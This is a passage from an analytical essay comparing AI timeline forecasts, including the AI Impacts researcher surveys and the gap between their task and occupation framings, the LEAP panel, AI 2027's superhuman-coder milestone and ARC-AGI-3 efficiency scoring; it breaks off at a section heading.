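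In training, the comparison goes the other way, because a person reaches the age of 30 on about 10^24 operations and a frontier model uses hundreds or thousands of times as many. Today's AI therefore seems more efficient than the brain at using what it has learned, but much less efficient at learning it. To explain this, one commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* suggested that evolution may have built brains larger than they would need to be with unlimited data, because an animal would have to live twice as long to get twice as much experience. A developer can instead collect more text and train a smaller model on it for longer. Another commenter replied that the larger system would still learn faster from anything new, and that this ability matters most for general intelligence.

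## Surveys of AI researchers: every task or every occupation

The forecasts so far start from an estimate of how much computing a brain does. AI Impacts has also asked AI researchers when they expect human-level AI, and two versions of its question produced dates 69 years apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. All had recently published at one of six leading AI venues.

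### Two wordings of one threshold

One group of respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A second group forecast full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives once it is possible to build machines that do the work of every occupation "better and more cheaply" than people. Grace and colleagues told both groups to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

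Both wordings define human-level AI by efficiency, measured in money. A machine that does a job very well but costs ten times the worker's wage meets neither definition, so a difference in the cost requirement cannot explain the gap between the two dates.

In every survey, respondents have put FAOL much later than HLMI. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, though, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance.

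| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2023 forecasts give a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which spanned the launch of ChatGPT, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL. Asking about occupations instead of tasks in the 2023 survey changed the 50% date by more than either of those shifts.

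The HLMI forecast combines answers from 1,714 people, and the FAOL forecast combines answers from 774. AI Impacts chose at random who saw which question, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, so the gap between the forecasts is unlikely to come from a difference between the two groups.

### From individual answers to one date

No respondent wrote "2047" or "2116" as the view of the field. Grace and colleagues calculated those years in three steps:

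1. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50.
2. For each respondent, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, to the three pairs. The curve gives that person's probability for every year.
3. They averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. If three people gave HLMI a 5%, 40% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050, the combined forecast for 2050 would be 45%. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

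Averaging the years themselves would not give a useful forecast, because Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years. A few such answers are enough to raise the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) to 784,000 years.

A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it usually cannot pass through three points. In an AI Impacts article, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found some very poor fits. One respondent had given a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Still, when Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with curves that match all three points exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

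The gap between HLMI and FAOL is also present in the answers before any fitting. Half the respondents named the years that went with fixed probabilities, and the other half named the probabilities that went with fixed years. These are the median answers:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
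| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The mismatch in the last row comes from a mistake in an earlier survey, which AI Impacts repeated to keep results comparable. The mismatch can't explain the gap, because respondents in the top three rows never saw the numbers of years in the last row and still put FAOL 50 years after HLMI.

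The table also shows that the 10% date for FAOL, 2037, is much earlier than the typical answer. The median respondent who was asked to name a year for a 10% chance chose one 40 years away, in about 2063. The average reaches 10% sooner because a minority gave FAOL a high chance of arriving early.

### What could explain the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning a change in answers caused by how a question is asked. The preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), also titled *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, lists several more specific possibilities.

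Respondents may have thought of occupations as including physical work, and of tasks as things done at a computer. The rest of the survey offers limited support for this idea. Respondents expected a machine to be able to install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, well before the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues also asked the FAOL group to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Computer and mathematical work was the most common category, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Some healthcare jobs, such as surgery, do need skilled hands, but manual trades did not make the top five.

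Some respondents may have forecast when employers would actually replace all workers, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. The mistake is easy to make because "full automation of labour" (FAOL) sounds like something that happens to an economy. Sarma and colleagues' review of AGI forecasting describes FAOL as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, which contradicts the survey's wording. If specialists can read the definition this way, respondents could have too, especially if they hurried through the questionnaire, which takes about 16 minutes.

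The order of the questions may also matter. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for the occupation they had named as one of the last. Someone who has just said that a job won't be automatable until 2100 can hardly say that all jobs will be automatable by 2050. The HLMI group had no such exercise, and some of them may have answered without thinking of the hardest tasks. The survey's forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem is weak evidence of this. It reached 50% in 27 years, three years after HLMI, even though a single task should not take longer than every task. The evidence is weak because the difference is small and human workers seldom solve such problems either.

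Finally, only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The FAOL group could allow for wars or other disasters that would set research back. Adamczewski's figures for the original method give HLMI a probability of more than 50% by 2051, and FAOL only 20%. For disruption alone to bring 50% down to 20%, respondents would have to see about a 60% chance of a disaster serious enough to delay automation past 2051. That seems far too high, so the missing instruction probably accounts for only a small part of the gap.

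The survey cannot test the other explanations separately, because the FAOL group received the different definition, the extra questions and the missing assumption all at once. Random assignment shows that these differences together produced later dates, but not which of them mattered. To find out, AI Impacts could give some respondents the FAOL definition without the questions about particular jobs, and give others the HLMI definition after those questions. Asking respondents afterwards whether they had pictured feasibility or adoption would test that explanation too.

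Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extrapolating those rates gave a median of 19 years to human level, much closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 years forecast for FAOL. This somewhat supports the HLMI date, although a single area of AI is much narrower than the full range of tasks that HLMI covers.

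### Asking for a year or for a probability

The way the question is asked changes the forecast date even when the definition is identical. Respondents asked how likely HLMI was by given years put a 50% chance at 2057, while those asked when HLMI would reach given probabilities put a 50% chance at 2040. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

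The same thing happens with single occupations. Adamczewski found that the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. Among respondents who were instead asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, 2043 was later than about 85% of the answers. The years given in a question may influence how long people expect to wait.

Changing only the question's format doubles the expected wait for HLMI, even though the machine must do the same things in either format. That provides a baseline for judging the larger gap between HLMI and FAOL, for which the expected wait is almost four times as long. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did, so the choice of question affected the date more than where respondents had been undergraduates.

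Question format cannot explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, since Grace and colleagues used both formats for each. But the effect of format on the answers makes it easier to believe that framing could shift a forecast by several decades.

### One headline date or two

Adamczewski argues that AI Impacts should combine HLMI and FAOL into one forecast, with equal weight on each, partly because they are nearly the same question and partly because readers tend to remember a single number and, if given two, can choose the one that suits them. Of the first 20 articles that Adamczewski found citing the preprint, six reported only the HLMI result, one reported both, and 13 reported neither.

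Adamczewski's combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. It also uses the median respondent's probability for each year, whereas Grace and colleagues used the average. This choice matters most for the late dates. With averaging, HLMI reaches 80% in 2110 and FAOL in 2843, because respondents who think automation will practically never happen hold the average down for centuries. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better method, and moderate confidence in combining the two questions.

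We can isolate the effect of the weights by keeping the original averaging and changing only the share given to each wording. The first and last dates below are published. The others are estimates that assume each probability rises steadily between the published points with the logarithm of the time since 2023.

| Weight on HLMI / FAOL | 50% chance by |
|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 2047 |
| 75 / 25 | about 2057 |
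| 69 / 31 (every answer counts equally) | about 2060 |
| 50 / 50 | about 2071 |
| 25 / 75 | about 2090 |
| 0 / 100 | 2116 |

Moving a quarter of the weight from HLMI to FAOL delays the date by 10 years at the top of the table and by 26 years at the bottom. Even the choice between weighting every answer equally and weighting each question equally changes the date by about a decade.

Whether to combine the answers to the two wordings depends on why they differ. If respondents were forecasting the same event and the wording led some to give dates that were too early and others dates that were too late, averaging may cancel part of the error. AI Impacts already combines the two answer formats, and Adamczewski points out that anyone who objects to combining wordings should object to that as well. But if many people in the FAOL group were forecasting adoption, their answers concern a different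 event, and including them makes a forecast of feasibility worse. The survey data don't show how many did so, and therefore don't determine how to weight the answers.

A combined date also hides how divided the FAOL group was. Adamczewski found that, for 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%, so the median year of 2116 describes neither cluster. Publishing both dates with their definitions seems safer than publishing 2073 alone, though Adamczewski is probably right that many readers would still quote only the earlier one.

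### The forecasts against events

Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that large framing effects are a sign of inaccuracy. Some of the survey's narrower forecasts can now be compared with what has happened. In 2023, respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem without further human help by 2050. Their example was the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize.

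Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026, about three years after the survey rather than the forecast 27. In November 2026, after Todd's article appeared, AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. The survey counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year of deciding to, so by that standard the forecast was off by slightly more.

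The newer 2024 survey in the series did no better on this question. The subtitle of AI Impacts' report on the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought". But for a problem of the Millennium type, Todd puts the survey's median at about 2054, four years later than in 2023. AI solved a problem of this type 21 months after the survey.

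Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared many predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were often too slow as well, including a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of this kind by the end of 2027. As a member of the LEAP forecasting panel, Todd also predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

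Most forecasters did correctly expect that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. The two findings are compatible because a machine can become able to do a job long before it changes the economy. This possible delay is also why it matters whether a respondent took FAOL to mean feasibility or adoption.

Researchers have not always revised their forecasts in the same direction. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in the surveys of 2022 and 2023. No one can score the main forecasts yet, because machines still cannot do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the 2023 survey's forecast was only a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. AI Impacts recommends treating all these dates as rough estimates.

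Respondents' forecasts about mathematics were wrong about the order of events as well as the speed. They expected a machine to be able to wire a house ten years before it could solve a famous mathematical problem. They also named computer and mathematical jobs more often than any others as the last that machines would be able to take over. If they put FAOL as late as 2116 partly because they expected those jobs to be automated last, that date was too late. But HLMI and FAOL both depend on the last skill machines acquire, and if that is surgery or house wiring, fast progress in mathematics may bring either date forward very little.

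## Forecasts that write a price, speed or number of copies into the definition

HLMI and FAOL both require machines to work more cheaply than people, so comparing them cannot show how much a price condition delays the forecast date. Three other forecasts specify efficiency numerically: a ceiling of $25 an hour, a limit of five times the cost of human labour, and a rule that a company must be able to run many fast copies on 5% of its computing budget. These numbers make it possible to estimate how each condition changes the forecast date.

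### Ten steps to AGI at $25 an hour

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the chance at 0.4%. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy essay contest and used its definition of AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This excludes a superhuman machine that is expensive and a cheap one with uneven skills. They set the price ceiling at $25 an hour for the work of one person, a quarter of the wage AI Impacts used in 2017.

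They divided the route to AGI into ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The table combines the last five, which cover avoiding disruption by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemics and economic depression.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
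| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies make cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| No disruption derails progress | 38% | 0.4% |

The price step has the lowest probability. Removing it raises the overall probability from 0.4% to 2.5%. Two other steps, on the speed of learning and the number of copies the world can run, also concern efficiency. The next table shows the effect of removing these steps one at a time, then the robots.

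| Steps removed | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Price | 2.5% |
| Price, chips and power | 5.4% |
| Price, chips and power, fast learning | 14% |
| Price, chips and power, fast learning, robots | 23% |

In this forecast, efficiency affects the answer far more than breadth does. The three efficiency steps together lower it by a factor of 34, while requiring robots, which extends the definition to physical work, lowers it by a factor of less than two.

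The recalculated figures are rough, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the later steps assuming that AGI was already cheap. Even the 60% for algorithms includes a limit on resources. One of them explained, in reply to a comment on the paper, that the algorithms had to be able to learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute". The figure should be higher for a machine with unlimited time and compute.

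### Whether the steps can be multiplied

Probabilities can be multiplied even when the steps depend on each other, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did this. For example, their 46% for chips and power assumes that cheap AGI already exists, which creates a strong reason to build factories. They would have given a much lower figure without that assumption.

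The 38% for avoiding disruption is harder to defend. If the first five steps have happened by 2043, no war or regulation stopped them, and little time remains for one to do so. The figure makes sense only if the earlier estimates describe a world without such disruptions. But even replacing 38% with 100% raises the answer only to 1.1%.

A commenter on the paper objected that success at one step can make up for failure at another. The commenter compared the method to putting the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average at 1/2^5, about 3%, because each quantity has an even chance of being above average. The right answer is 50%, since a high value for one can offset a low value for another. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips. In their reply, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders rejected the comparison and said that conditional probabilities deal with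 the problem. Conditional probabilities do account for correlation, but they account for substitution only if each step allows for it. The commenter later acknowledged that the price step does, because it includes the possibility of algorithms much more efficient than the brain.

The commenter also disputed the 40% for fast learning, arguing that people learn most physical skills within ten years and a developer can train thousands of copies of an AI at once, so learning time should not be an obstacle over two decades. The respondent answered that AGI might arrive as late as 2038, leaving about four years to train it for nearly every job, and that copies help less when the training has to take place in the real world. Self-driving cars had needed fleets of real vehicles because simulations were imperfect, and the respondent found it hard to imagine software becoming the world's best swimming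 instructor by practising on huge numbers of children. The respondent did say that a higher estimate might be right for this step.

This dispute depends on how many kinds of work the definition covers. If it covered only research and office work, swimming lessons would not matter. The commenter expected that AI able to do research would solve the physical tasks soon afterwards.

### How much computation $25 buys

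The 16% for price depends on how much computation AGI needs. The commenter understood Allyn-Feuer and Sanders to assume 1 million to 10 million operations for each signal that crosses a synapse, whereas Carlsmith had allowed 1 to 100. At 10^14 signals a second, the middle of Carlsmith's range for the signal rate, the higher assumption gives 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s for a brain.

The table estimates what such hardware costs. It uses Epoch AI's price for the average AI chip at the end of 2025 and its growth rate of 49% a year, and spreads the price over three years of continuous use.

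| Computation needed (FLOP/s) | Cost per hour, end of 2025 | Falls to $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | $0.43 | Already has |
| 10^17 | $43 | 2027 |
| 10^19 | $4,300 | 2038 |
| 10^20 | $43,000 | 2044 |
| 10^21 | $430,000 | 2050 |

Even with this very high estimate for the brain, hardware would be only one to seven years late. By the start of 2043, $25 an hour would buy about 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so software 2 to 20 times more efficient than the brain would close the gap. On these assumptions, the 16% estimate looks too low. It is easier to defend if chips improve at AI Impacts' slow rate of 16% a year, because the software would then have to be 140 to 1,400 times more efficient than the brain.

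The larger doubt is whether AGI needs as much computation as this estimate gives the brain. The commenter pointed out that copying the visual cortex would, on these figures, take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used, yet software already matched people on many tests of perception. Boston Dynamics robots seemed to control their movements better than small animals do, with close to one operation per synapse. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they did not think AGI would have to simulate neurons precisely, and that AI was already far better than brains at some tasks. They still expected early AGI to be expensive and uneven.

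The evidence since 2023 favours the commenter's view. Models that use a trillion parameters per token already do many long software tasks, with about ten million times less computation than the lower estimate of 10^20. AI that did everything else might need far more, but a price estimate that assumes millions of operations per signal is a poor guide to its running cost.

### A price clause with a higher probability

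Tom Davidson used a similar definition in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy and arrived at a much higher probability. He defined AGI as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. He put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 8%, and considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

He ignored almost everything about how AI works. In the simplest version of his method, every year since 1956, when the field began, is a trial that might have produced AGI. Suppose the chance of success in the first year was 1 in X. After n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years is

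m / (X − 1 + n + m).

With X = 300, 64 failures by 2020 and 16 years to go, this gives 16/379, or 4%. With X = 100, it gives 9%. Davidson's 8% also reflects versions that count researchers' work or computing power instead of years.

The price clause can affect this formula's answer only by changing X, which Davidson chose by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies. A forecaster who thought the clause made success in the first year three times less likely might raise X from 100 to 300, which would cut the answer by about half. In the 2043 paper, the price step alone cuts the answer to about a sixth of what it would otherwise be.

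Davidson's forecast did not require robots or the production of chips and power. If we remove those steps from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's chain, so that the two forecasts use nearly the same definition, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's probability becomes 1.4%. That is still far below Davidson's 8%, although his deadline is seven years earlier. The remaining gap comes from the methods. Sarma and colleagues similarly concluded that people who share a definition of AGI, and even an employer and a set of data, often still disagree about when it will arrive.

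### Five times human cost, by majority vote

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) allows a higher price. It reports a survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

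- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Its inference cost is at most five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

Under the first condition, a system can fail at up to a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. If it exceeds that limit in even one occupation, such as actuarial work, it does not qualify, however good it is at everything else. The definition compares AI with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard does not rise if workers later use better tools. It does not fix professionals' pay at 2025 levels, so the price limit would fall if wages fell.

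The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist, by the panel's judgement, before 2100. Assuming it does, experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

Multiplying the medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance by about 2057, so the experts' 50% date is later than 2050. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The same calculation gives roughly a 25% chance by 2043, about 60 times the figure in the 2043 paper. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, because the panel's AGI needs no robots and can cost five times as much.

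The panel did not forecast AGI with a different price limit, but the formula for the wait between the any-cost and human-cost thresholds gives a rough idea of how the limit affects the forecast date. The right-hand column shows the results if the first system with the required skills costs 1,000 times as much as a person.

| Yearly fall in cost | Lowering the limit from 5 times to human cost | Removing the limit |
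|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4 years later | 13 years earlier |
| 5-fold | 1 year later | 3.3 years earlier |
| 10-fold | 8 months later | 2.3 years earlier |

Setting the cost limit at human cost instead of five times human cost moves the forecast date little compared with the 26 years between the experts' 25% and 75% dates. Having any cost limit could move it more, but only if the first capable system is very expensive.

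The Forecasting Research Institute also summarises the definition in a footnote as the first year when a commercial system outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This summary leaves out the price limit and replaces the 90th percentile with the best human performance. Anyone who relies on the footnote will compare the 2050 forecast with the wrong forecasts.

#### What the panel's opinion adds

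The question resolves when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that AGI exists, without anyone measuring 90% of the tasks in every office job. A panelist who expects a system to meet both conditions in 2045, but thinks most colleagues will take three years to accept it, should answer 2048. The panel could also agree too early, if an impressive system persuades most panelists before it meets the conditions.

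*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier question of this kind, which asked what share of panelists in 2030 would say that AI progress had been rapid. The Institute had treated the answers in its write-up as the probability of rapid progress, but the two can differ. Suppose someone is 60% sure that progress will be rapid, and expects 80% of panelists to report rapid progress if it happens and 10% to report it if it doesn't. The share they expect is then 52%, eight points below their probability of rapid progress. The Institute corrected its wording, but defended questions that it can score and maintained that its main findings held.

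The AGI question avoids that confusion because it asks for the probability of a majority. Forecasters are still predicting an opinion, and the majority rule probably makes their dates slightly later. Claims about AGI tend to be contentious, and a panelist who is unsure whether a system beats the best actuaries can easily justify waiting to agree that it is AGI.

The panel may be underestimating how fast AI will progress. When the survey began, the longest software task that any model could complete 80% of the time took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected the time horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028.

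Experts also thought AI could transform society without meeting the definition. They gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did, but their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

### The superhuman coder

The strictest efficiency condition belongs to a forecast about a single skill. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) accompanied a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Its target was a "superhuman coder", a system that meets all of these conditions:

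- **Skill:** It does the coding that AI research involves, such as implementing experiments. It does not have to choose which experiments to run.
- **Speed:** On average, each agent finishes its tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.
- **Number:** The company can run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers.
- **Cost:** All the agents together use 5% of the company's computing budget.

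Speed here means the time a whole task takes, so an agent that writes code quickly may still fail on speed if it has to start again several times.

An example with invented numbers shows how demanding this requirement is. A company employs 1,000 research engineers at $1 million a year each and spends $20 billion a year on computing. Five per cent of the computing budget is $1 billion, which equals the engineers' total pay. For that, the company must be able to run 30,000 agents that each do the work of 30 top engineers, or the work of 900,000 engineers in all. One engineer's work would then cost about $1,100 a year, so the ratio of AI cost to human cost is about 1/900. LEAP's definition allows a ratio of 5, which is 4,500 times higher.

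The condition becomes easier to meet as companies spend more on computing. If the company in the example spent $200 billion instead of $20 billion, a cost ratio of 1/90 would be enough. Two companies with identical software could therefore get different verdicts because one has larger data centres.

If coding agents first matched the best engineers at the same cost, a further 900-fold fall in cost would take 17 years at 1.5-fold a year, 4.2 years at fivefold or three years at tenfold. The three median forecasts of April 2025 were 2028, 2030 and 2033, which left three to eight years for agents to reach both the skill and the efficiency. The forecasters must have expected agents to be much cheaper than engineers by the time they were as good, or costs to fall very fast. Part of this is plausible because software already works faster than people type.

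*Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* is more sceptical. It argues that an AI that can do realistic eight-hour coding tasks in a controlled setting might still be very far from one that does every coding task in AI research at a reasonable cost and 30 times the speed of the best engineer. All the forecasters took the first of these systems as a rough intermediate point.

### From a number of copies to a hiring decision

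In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, replaced its timelines model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced a new coding milestone, the Automated Coder. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, described the superhuman coder as a similar but somewhat stronger milestone.

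The new definition replaces a fixed price, speed and number of copies with the company's own judgement, which still depends on all three. A company would not give up its engineers for agents that were brilliant but took a month over every task, or that used up the computers it needed for experiments.

The model also covers broader milestones. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and its definition includes no condition on price.

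| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Even chance before 2029 | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Between April and December 2025, Lifland's coding milestone became easier to meet, but his forecast date moved about two years later, so the new forecasting model affected the date more than the new definition did. By November 2026, he and Daniel Kokotajlo were forecasting a milestone that includes research as well as coding, and they expected it sooner than either had expected coding alone in April.

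The April dates come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which attributed the change mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Relying on time horizons made the forecast sensitive to assumptions about how they grow. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) pointed out that one of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters, which controls whether that growth speeds up, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

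Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reduced this dependence by forecasting from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The wait is then

doubling time × log2((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. This gives 21 months from August 2026, or about May 2028. The date depends much more on the present uplift than on how strict the milestone is. Requiring an uplift of 32, the median in the full model, would add less than four months, while starting from a present uplift of 1.04 moves the date to 2030. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower limit, based on a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards. Anthropic's employees had reported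 an uplift of 4 in April, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

The November forecast followed new evidence about speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that the central estimate puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found that progress on their numerical predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The two results measure different things, and the newer one depends on an uncertain estimate for one company.

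The forecasts since August also assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier ones were unclear about this. A forecast that allowed for regulation or a deliberate pause would give later dates for the same milestones.

### Breadth against efficiency

| Definition | Skills | Highest cost allowed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones | $25 an hour | 0.4% by 2043 |
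| LEAP | 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation | 5 times human cost | About 40% by 2050 |
| Superhuman coder | Coding for AI research | About 1/900 of human cost in the example, at 30 times the speed | 50% by 2028, 2030 or 2033 |

The narrowest definition has by far the strictest efficiency condition and still gets the earliest dates. Different people made the forecasts, however, so the dates don't show that breadth delays AI more than efficiency does. Comparing forecasts by one person is fairer. In April 2025, Lifland expected AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks only a year after the superhuman coder. He thought automated coders would speed up the research needed for everything else, so in his view breadth adds little time once the coders are cheap, fast and numerous. Many of the LEAP panelists presumably disagree, since they place AGI around 2050.

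The efficiency condition also has a different purpose in each definition. A superhuman coder can accelerate research only if a company can run many copies quickly, so a single expensive copy would not be enough. LEAP's limit excludes systems too expensive to compete for most office work, but allows some that cost more than the people they would replace. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat $25 an hour as the price at which AI could take over ordinary jobs throughout the economy.

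A forecaster can use the logarithmic formula to convert a date from one price limit to another, given an estimate of how fast costs fall. If costs fall fivefold each year, tightening LEAP's limit to the superhuman coder's 1/900 would add at most about five years. No similar formula exists for adding an occupation to the list, because the delay depends on whether that occupation is the last one machines learn.

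## ARC-AGI-3: matching people in moves, money and energy

The forecasts with price limits concern systems that do not exist yet. ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games released in March 2026, allows a similar comparison for existing models, because people have played the same games. ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the games, counts a system as AGI if it can learn every skill that people can learn, and "as efficiently as a human can" (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The definition does not specify which resource to measure efficiency by, and Astra, the model that OpenAI released in September 2026, is more efficient than people with one resource and less efficient with two others.

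The idea comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize. The paper defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills across some range of tasks, taking into account what it started with, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. Skill alone is a poor measure, because unlimited practice can make a program excellent at one game but useless at another. By this definition, if two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed less help and practice is more intelligent. Chollet did not present this as the one true definition.

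### Games without instructions

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and require only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Of the 135 games, ARC Prize published 25, keeps 55 "semi-private" for testing commercial models, and reserves 55 for its annual contest.

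About 500 members of the public played candidate games they had not played before at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

The score depends on the number of moves. If a person finishes a level in h moves and the AI takes a moves, the AI scores (h / a)^2 for that level, up to a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that takes 20 moves where a person takes 10 scores 25%. Later levels count for more. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as a person on a level.

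At first, h was the number of moves the second-best player needed. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a single lucky choice could set that standard, so the foundation switched to the median number of moves among players who finished the level.

A score of 100% is still much better than a typical person's. Players completed the public games in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on these games. "Humans can solve 100%" is true of the panel as a whole, because each game was finished by at least one person, but some players failed to finish 24 of the 25 public games. A forecaster who used the average tester as the standard would have set the threshold at about 50%.

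### Fewer moves than the median player

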